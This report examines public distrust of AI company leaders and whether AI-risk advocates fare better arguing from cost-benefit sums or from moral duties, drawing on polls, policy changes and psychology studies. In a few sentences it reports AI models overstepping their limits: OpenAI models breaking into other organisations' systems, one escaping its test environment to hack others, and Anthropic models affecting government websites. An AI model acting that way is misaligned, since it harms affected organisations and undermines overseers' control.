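In a poll CNBC published in August 2026, about 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34 answered the question "who do you trust to act responsibly on AI?" for nine executives. According to *Young People Hate AI CEOs* (Wilkins, 2026), 81% chose "don't trust" for Alex Karp of the data company Palantir, 71% for Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, 70% for Musk and 69% for Altman. Microsoft's Satya Nadella did best, but only 35% trusted him.

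Young people distrusted Zuckerberg about as much as Altman, even though Zuckerberg is much better known for running social networks than for arguing that AI's benefits justify its dangers. This suggests that most of the distrust comes from something other than this argument, such as wealth, politics or how these men's earlier products turned out.

Older people and specialists have doubts too. The Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reported that 59% of US adults and 55% of AI experts had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. The experts were almost as doubtful as the public, though they probably knew the companies' arguments far better.

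Hale (2026) reports in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* that three in five people in Britain are not fans of the big AI companies. But YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* found tobacco and gambling firms far more unpopular, so people can evidently dislike an industry without having a theory about its executives' ethics.

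Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) found that Americans dislike AI companies and their leaders and think both have too much influence on lawmakers. Americans also want lawmakers to rein in AI but don't trust either party to do it, so some of this distrust may extend to anyone with power over the technology.

The wording of survey questions about trust limits what the answers can show. YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (November 2026) asked Americans about "the leaders of major AI companies". Someone who thinks these leaders lie could give the same answer as someone who thinks they are honest but reckless.

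### "Some bad things"

Altman came close to stating a consequentialist trade-off in an interview with Politico in the autumn of 2026. Asked how OpenAI's view of regulation differed from Anthropic's, he said that "the world should accept some bad things happening" for the benefits of AI and for people's agency, according to *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the 'bad things'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). He expected people to do "orders of magnitude" more good than bad with AI. He also said that the world should accept risks it understands but not "the really catastrophic risk".

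Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, cited Altman's remark as a reason for distrust. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) quotes him as saying, "You cannot trust billionaires to make decisions to keep us safe." Khanna left out Altman's exception for catastrophes.

But Khanna's complaint was about who decides. Most people already accept that cars will kill some users and other people, so a transport minister who said so would not be saying anything new. Altman was asking the public to accept harms from a product he sells. He also spoke a few months after OpenAI's models had broken into other organisations' systems without authorisation, so listeners had a recent example of the "bad things" and a reason to doubt that OpenAI could limit them.

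Altman's defence wasn't purely consequentialist. He thought it would be wrong to shut people out of "agency over the future they should have", which is closer to a claim about what people are owed. The episode shows that a politician could use a remark about costs and benefits against the person who made it, but not that the remark changed anyone's mind about him.

### A company that might be worth destroying

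In November 2023, the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board's mission was to ensure that advanced AI benefits all of humanity. When executives warned that the company might collapse, Helen Toner, one of the directors, reportedly replied that its destruction could be consistent with the mission. This trade-off between the company's survival and its mission angered OpenAI's own staff.

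Toner's remark was a defensible reading of OpenAI's charter, under which the company's main duty is to humanity. To the staff, it meant that a director would let their workplace fail for the sake of people she had never met. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter quoting the remark, in which they called on the board to resign and threatened to move to Microsoft. Altman returned within five days, and Toner left the board.

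The employees' reaction resembles how participants reacted to Amy when she put strangers before her grandson. The employees could decide that they couldn't count on Toner without thinking she was a bad person. But most would probably have signed even if Toner had said nothing, because the board had barely explained the dismissal, many of them liked Altman, and the crisis threatened a share sale that would have made some of them rich.

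Toner later said that the directors had stopped trusting Altman because he withheld information from them and misrepresented what was happening at the company, so on her account the dispute began with an ordinary complaint about honesty. Her earlier remark might have reassured an outsider worried about dangerous AI, because it meant that at least one director would put the public's safety before the company's survival, but it gave no such reassurance to the staff, who would have been harmed by the company's collapse.

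### Promises that depend on competitors

AI companies have tried to earn trust by publishing rules for themselves. In 2023, Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026, it replaced the policy with a version that dropped this commitment to pause on its own. Anthropic reasoned that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that it would not help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models.

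OpenAI had already included a similar exception in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. The policy lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

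The reasoning in both cases is again the "better us" argument. If a careful company does good by staying near the front, a promise that would make it fall behind does harm. This may be correct, but it leaves the public with the problem that Hodgson raised about promises between act-utilitarians. People wanted a commitment to pause mainly because they expected competition to tempt companies to carry on, so a commitment that gives way to competition offers little assurance.

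Consequentialist reasoning and a broken promise are hard to separate here, because both companies gave that reasoning as their ground for changing the promise. They also had a self-interested reason to change it, since a company that doesn't pause keeps its customers. Both companies announced and explained their changes, which is better than quietly ignoring the old rules, and they may have learned something since 2023 about how rivals and governments behave. But people can reasonably ask what would make either company revise a new commitment too.

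Amodei answers such doubts by writing that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that "we would stop" if the company ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic had recently pushed back its release schedule and delayed the initial training of its next model by six weeks. These delays give his claim some support, though six weeks is a small sacrifice compared with giving up the lead.

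### Two limits on military use

Anthropic kept two other limits even when doing so was expensive. Early in 2026, the US Department of Defense demanded the right to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for any lawful purpose. Amodei refused to drop restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, and the government designated the company a supply-chain risk.

He gave different reasons for the two limits. He objected to mass domestic surveillance on principle, arguing that it was incompatible with democratic values. His objection to autonomous weapons was that today's AI is too unreliable, and he accepted that such weapons might one day be vital to national defence. The second limit could therefore lapse if the technology improved. For the moment both limits held, and an outside observer didn't need to know which kind of reason lay behind each.

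Partner choice theory predicts that people will trust someone who keeps a rule even when doing so harms their own interests. Claude rose to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps within days of the refusal. This is consistent with the prediction, but the dispute also gave the app enormous free publicity, and many of the new users may have disliked the administration or agreed with Anthropic about surveillance. People can also download a free app without trusting its maker with a dangerous technology.

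The government reacted in the opposite way. In September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the supply chain risk designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, November 2026). A month before that ruling, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

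If the government's stated reason was sincere, it distrusted Anthropic for having limits at all. A customer who wants a supplier to do whatever is lawful does not want one that reliably refuses some lawful requests. The two sides disagreed about who should decide how the military uses AI. Consequentialist reasoning had little to do with the dispute, and nobody accused Anthropic of breaking a promise.

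### Asking to be slowed down

In September 2026, Amodei called for the industry to slow AI development, and Altman and Musk responded favourably. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, asked why companies needed the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). One answer is the "better us" argument that a company slowing down alone would hand the lead to someone less careful, but people who doubt that argument will see it as an excuse.

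Critics who wanted regulation were suspicious too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but objected to Amodei's interests, pointing out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thought Trump foolish to reject regulation but didn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. The AP-NORC poll found that most Americans also think AI is developing too fast, so disagreement about the danger can't explain all of the distrust.

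Suspicion of this kind is hard to answer with evidence, because someone who already sees warnings about AI as marketing can count each new one as more advertising. Days before Amodei's essay, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned and warned that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Although Coxon gave up his job to make this point, Sacks suggested that the resignation was "orchestrated", as Hallas (2026) reports in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*. Trent similarly describes existential risk as Anthropic's marketing department.

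In October, Anthropic showed lawmakers a draft bill that would let the government block a model that imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). Critics said the bill let technology firms dictate acceptable body counts and put a price on human life, as Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports.

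The complaint resembles the anger at companies that price lives, but the bill set a threshold for government action rather than valuing a life at a fiftieth of a billion dollars. Curi notes that state laws in California and elsewhere also define AI catastrophes by the number of deaths. Some safety advocates had a more practical objection. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they were "viscerally angry" because they thought the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Anthropic said it would revise the bill.

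Officials were also unhappy that Amodei had met Trump in late September without mentioning incidents in which Anthropic's models affected government websites. The company told officials about the incidents on 8 October. "They were hiding the ball," one official told Curi. Anthropic says it briefed the White House and the affected agencies once its reviews were complete. Whichever account is fairer, the complaint was about candour, and officials could have made it about a company with any moral outlook.

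Amodei published the second part of his proposals on 30 November. He wants Congress to require risk assessments, outside audits and independent evaluators working inside AI companies. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block training or releases. He thinks only a law can make every company comply.

Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. According to VandeHei and Allen, he argued that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of such rules, while the many businesses that build small custom models cannot. Advocates of regulation reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially if anyone can download and alter them.

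Sacks could be right about who would gain even if Amodei is sincere, because a rule can make AI safer and also protect the companies that are already ahead. Lawmakers can test the charge without first settling Amodei's motives, by checking details of the plan such as whether small developers would be exempt and who would appoint the evaluators. Someone who distrusts Amodei has even more reason to want inspectors inside his company, as long as he doesn't choose them.

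## AI risk arguments as calculations or as commitments

An advocate who wants the government to license the training of the largest AI models can defend the demand in two ways. One is an expected-value sum, in which each outcome counts in proportion to its probability. Suppose licensing would lower the chance that AI kills everyone by 0.1 percentage points, but would also delay medicines that could have saved 2 million people. With 8 billion people alive, licensing is worth

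0.001 × 8 billion − 2 million = 6 million lives.

The other defence is that companies have a duty not to risk other people's lives without their permission, so nobody may train such a model until a public authority allows it.

The figures in the sum are invented, but anyone can see how the conclusion depends on them. If licensing lowered the risk by only 0.02 percentage points, it would save 1.6 million lives on average and lose 2 million, so the advocate would have to oppose it. The sum leaves out who is creating the danger and whether anyone agreed to it. Listeners also can't tell from it what the advocate would refuse to do even if the total were very large.

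The duty puts responsibility on the companies, but it doesn't specify how large a risk must be before it counts as a gamble, and every driver exposes pedestrians to some risk. It also leaves out the patients who die waiting for the medicines, and it treats a government's permission as everybody's.

An advocate could sincerely believe both versions. A consequentialist may think a rule against gambling with lives saves the most people, and someone who sees that rule as a duty still needs a rough estimate of the risk to know when it applies.

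### Practical and moral reasons

In *Core Values Versus Common Sense* (Kreps and Monin, 2014), participants read opinions from political leaders, business leaders and ordinary people, who cited costs and benefits, cited rights and duties, or gave no reason. Participants thought the speakers who cited costs and benefits were less committed to their views and less authentic than those who cited rights and duties. In one study, citing costs and benefits made a statement seem slightly less moral than giving no reason, according to Kreps's summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology.

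By this reasoning, an advocate who adds "it would save 6 million lives on average" to a demand for licences could seem less committed than one who simply makes the demand. But people don't necessarily trust someone who seems committed, since fanatics seem committed too. The study also used real quotations from presidents' State of the Union addresses, and these concerned different policies, so participants may have been responding partly to the policies. One quotation proposed letting older people buy into Medicare, saying this "won't add a dime to the deficit". Another promised to lift working families out of poverty because "there must be dignity for all workers".

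*Leaders' Use of Moral Justifications Increases Policy Support* (Van Zant and Moore, 2015) compared moral and practical reasons for the same policy. In one case, a chief executive wanted to give employees free healthy meals, either to improve their well-being or so that they would work longer hours and take fewer sick days. In another, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *It's the right thing to do*, an official wanted to fund a retirement planning agency, either so that retirees could live in comfort and dignity or so that they would not drain public funds. Participants supported policies more when leaders gave the moral reason, apparently because they thought better of those leaders' character. When they already knew a leader had good character, they supported the policy whichever reason the leader gave.

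However, the moral reasons were also about consequences, since employees' well-being is a result of free meals just as longer hours are. The two reasons differed mainly in who would benefit, so the experiments are better evidence against appealing to self-interest than against counting lives. An advocate who counts the effects on everyone might do as well as Van Zant and Moore's moral leaders, but a chief executive who supported licensing because it would protect the company's lead probably would not.

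### Positions that are hard to negotiate

Moral arguments can also make a dispute harder to settle. *No Compromise* (Ryan, 2017) found that people who see an issue as one of right and wrong are more likely to oppose compromises on it, punish politicians who compromise, and give up material gains. In one study, 1,610 people gave their views on five political issues. Those who connected an issue with their core moral beliefs were less willing to compromise on it, even if their position was not extreme. In another, 1,345 people chose between two candidates who shared their view on Social Security, one of whom called the issue negotiable. People who moralised the issue were less willing to vote for that candidate, according to Pacific Standard's *Why Political Compromise Is So Hard*.

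Ryan measured attitudes that people already held, so his studies don't show that a speaker can create this stubbornness. In *Moral frames are persuasive and moralize attitudes*, Kodapanakkal, Brandt and colleagues (2022) tested whether a speaker can, using messages against two technologies, crime surveillance and hiring algorithms. Some participants read that the technology was harmful, unfair or a threat to freedom. Others read that it was expensive and inefficient, and a control group read a neutral description.

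Moral and practical messages turned people against the technologies about equally. But the moral messages made people more likely to see the issue in moral terms (*d* between 0.16 and 0.55), and the practical ones made them slightly less likely to (*d* between 0.10 and 0.20). In the last of the three experiments, 1,015 people also played a bargaining game for money against someone with the opposite view of hiring algorithms. Compared with the control group, those who had read the moral message conceded slightly less (*d* = 0.16), and those who had read the practical message conceded about the same amount.

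The effect on bargaining was small and may not appear on every subject. *Green and Good?* (2024) tested morally framed climate messages on 715 US adults and reported results contrary to warnings about the side effects of such messages.

Legislators drafting a licensing law would have to bargain over how large a model must be to need a licence, how long the regulator may take to decide, and whether universities are exempt. Supporters who have learned to see any unlicensed training as a gamble with lives may treat each exemption as a betrayal. Their opposition could defeat a useful law, but it could also stop companies from weakening the law until it does nothing. Advocates could reduce the problem by saying which parts of their demand are matters of principle and which are open to negotiation.

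### Tests of AI risk messages

Most tests of AI messages measure what people think about AI afterwards, not what they think of the speaker. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain in the first half of 2024. Participants read five headlines about either AI catastrophes, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits, while a control group read none. In the two experiments that used a 5-point scale, the catastrophe headlines raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 and 0.25 points. These headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which participants thought more likely than catastrophes throughout.

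Hoes and Gilardi measured 19 outcomes, including support for AI regulation and willingness to sign a petition, but they did not measure trust in the messenger. The headlines had no real messenger, because ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of the *New York Times*.

Campaigners have tested which dangers to talk about. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk did worst of all the themes. They recommend talking about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women. The message that worked with all of them began with current problems such as jobs, privacy and harm to children, then moved to an OpenAI model that had escaped its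 test environment and hacked others, and finally to future catastrophes.

These results are about the subject of an argument, so an advocate could follow the campaigners' advice and still argue from a calculation or from a commitment. For example, "AI will take 5 million jobs" is a calculation about a nearby harm, while "nobody may risk human extinction" is a commitment about a distant one.

No experiment seems to have tested whether people trust a speaker less for supporting an AI policy demand with a calculation than for presenting the same demand as a duty. Such an experiment would need to keep the speaker, the policy and the stated size of the danger the same in both versions. It should also include a version with both arguments, since real advocates can use both.

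### Saying a number in public

Many researchers and executives now state a probability, often called p(doom), that AI will cause a catastrophe. In one survey that Hoes and Gilardi cite, machine learning researchers gave a median estimate of 5% for outcomes as bad as human extinction. *Big bang, low bar* defends taking such risks seriously against critics who call the warnings fearmongering. As its title suggests, the larger the possible disaster, the less likely it needs to be before people should investigate it.

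Giving a probability for an AI risk is making a forecast, which doesn't commit the speaker to a moral theory. Someone who puts the risk at 10% might conclude that companies should carry on because the benefits are larger, or that nobody has the right to run such a risk. Listeners may still take the number as a sign that the speaker is calculating, particularly if the speaker keeps working for an AI company.

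Estimates of AI risk can also change quickly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on an evening at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Before the event, the median estimate among 89 attendees was a 50% chance that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment if its development went unimpeded. Afterwards it was 70%. Of those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them, while 20% of the self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them.

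The attendees had chosen to come and were already worried, so they can't represent the public. But if one evening can move an estimate by 20 points, an official has reason to ask how far to trust a calculation based on such estimates. A claim of near-certainty is also vulnerable, because critics need to cast doubt on only one step. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, challenges Yudkowsky and Soares in this way, questioning each step from an intelligence explosion to human extinction.

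### "Be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter"

In March 2023, Yudkowsky argued in *Time* that governments should agree to ban large AI training runs everywhere. He wrote that they should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if a country outside the agreement was building a large computing cluster. He also thought nuclear powers should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent such training.

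Critics accused Yudkowsky of calling for violence, and some said he wanted nuclear strikes. He replied that he had proposed neither a nuclear first strike nor violence by private individuals. He wanted states to enforce a ban whose terms everyone would know in advance. He explained that he had mentioned airstrikes because politics rests on force and a writer who proposes a policy shouldn't hide this behind euphemisms.

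The same policy can be presented as sacrificing some people to save more, or as enforcing a law. In *Time*, Yudkowsky asked readers to fear a war between countries less than a breach of his proposed ban on large AI training runs, which weighs some deaths against a greater number. In his reply, he put more emphasis on a rule that people could avoid breaking. The case also differs from the footbridge dilemma because whoever runs the data centre is creating the danger and could stop. But a cleaner there may have no say in what the centre trains, and most people killed in a resulting war would have had nothing to do with the centre.

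In a 2008 essay, *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, Yudkowsky had warned against harming people for the greater good, arguing that people are too prone to self-serving mistakes to trust themselves with such reasoning. Few readers of *Time* would have known this. Nobody measured whether his remark reduced trust in him or in other advocates, so the outcry shows only that opponents could use the remark against him. If he had written "with effective enforcement", he might have avoided the outcry, but readers who later worked out what enforcement meant could have felt misled.

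### Shared demands without a shared theory

An open letter can take a position without giving the moral reasoning behind it. The 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a ban on developing AI that far surpasses humans, to last until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for it. The signatories, who are unlikely to agree on what makes an act right, included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the populist strategist Steve Bannon, Prince Harry, and Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI.

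The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls such a result an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people accept the same conclusion for different reasons. Readers can't infer from the statement that its signatories would push someone off a bridge to save others. They may also find a signatory they already agree with, which should help if the agreement effect works outside the laboratory.

The statement combines a condition about results, that the technology be safe, with one about consent. This made it easier to sign, but signatories could disagree once somebody claimed to have met the conditions. A signatory who worries only about extinction would lift the ban if the technology proved safe, while one who thinks that building a superior mind is an affront to human dignity would still want to keep it.

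In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 open letter, more than 1,100 AI company employees asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Some may have signed because they thought slower progress would save lives, others because they thought their employers had no right to impose the risk. They could work together on the tools without agreeing on the reason, but might disagree about when to use them.

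### Should advocates speak of commitments?

Advocates have reason to speak of duties instead of expected lives only if people distrust consequentialist reasoning itself. Kreps and Monin's results give some support to this idea, but the dilemma experiments suggest that people object mostly to a willingness to harm someone. In the soldier experiment, for example, the reason given for the verdict made no significant difference when the verdict respected the soldier's wishes.

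*Beyond Trolleyology* describes four further studies that separate attention to consequences from attention to moral rules. American participants thought of someone they considered morally exceptional and guessed how that person would answer a series of dilemmas. Sensitivity to rules made a person seem moral, while sensitivity to consequences made little difference. An advocate might therefore gain more by saying what they would never do to anyone than by leaving out the numbers.

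The advice also assumes that a penalty measured on strangers, mayors and advisers applies to advocates. It plausibly does, since listeners have to judge an advocate's goodwill too. But the penalty is a greater risk for advocates of airstrikes than for advocates of licensing, who aren't proposing to kill anyone and may be siding with the majority. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely US voters, majorities in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to deregulation, and 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. Bostyn and colleagues suggest that policymakers might even gain support by backing a sacrifice that most people favour.

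Commitments help only if advocates mean them and keep them. If an advocate privately decides by calculating consequences but talks of duty for effect, being found out could damage trust more than candour would have. Even a sincere advocate may later change their mind. *Hypocritical Flip-Flop, or Courageous Evolution?* (Kreps, Laurin and Merritt, 2017) studied reactions to politicians who changed their minds about the death penalty or same-sex marriage. Audiences thought politicians were more hypocritical if their original stance had been moral rather than practical. Kreps told the University of Utah that leaders who take a moral stance look inspiring at first, but "they end up looking worse if they change their minds".

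Van Zant and Moore seem to have found the opposite. In their last experiment, a chief executive promised a pay rise and then failed to deliver it. Participants were less outraged if the executive had called the rise fair than if the executive had said it would keep staff productive. But the politicians had changed their opinions, whereas this executive had run into unexpected economic trouble, as the Association for Psychological Science's *CEOs Perceived as Moral Rally More Support* explains. People may more easily forgive someone who can't keep a moral promise than someone who no longer believes in it.

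AI companies that drop a safety commitment because of competition fall somewhere between the two, since they could keep it if they accepted a competitive disadvantage. Advocates can limit the danger by making promises they can keep whatever others do, such as never exaggerating evidence or supporting violence. How firmly they speak matters too. Kellogg Insight reports that the more certainty people express in a position, the more hypocritical they seem if they later contradict it.

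Officials may need the numbers in any case. US federal agencies have had to compare the costs and benefits of major regulations since 1981, so an agency can't justify a licensing rule just by saying that gambling with lives is wrong. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* draws on surveys from 2022 and 2023, but officials' views on AI don't show which arguments would persuade them. An advocate could give officials a full estimate of costs and benefits and speak to the public about duties, as long as neither audience would feel deceived if it learned what the other had been told.

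Safety regulators already combine the two kinds of argument. Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggests a limit that works like a duty. Under it, an activity should not normally expose members of the public to a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000, even for the wider good of society. Below that limit, whoever creates the risk must weigh costs against benefits and keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth.

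An advocate could demand the same of AI companies. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger thought that 10% was too low an estimate of the chance of extinction within ten years. Spread evenly, a 10% chance is about 1% a year, roughly a hundred times the British limit. A regulator would still have to decide whose estimate to use, and some experts put the risk low enough to meet the limit.
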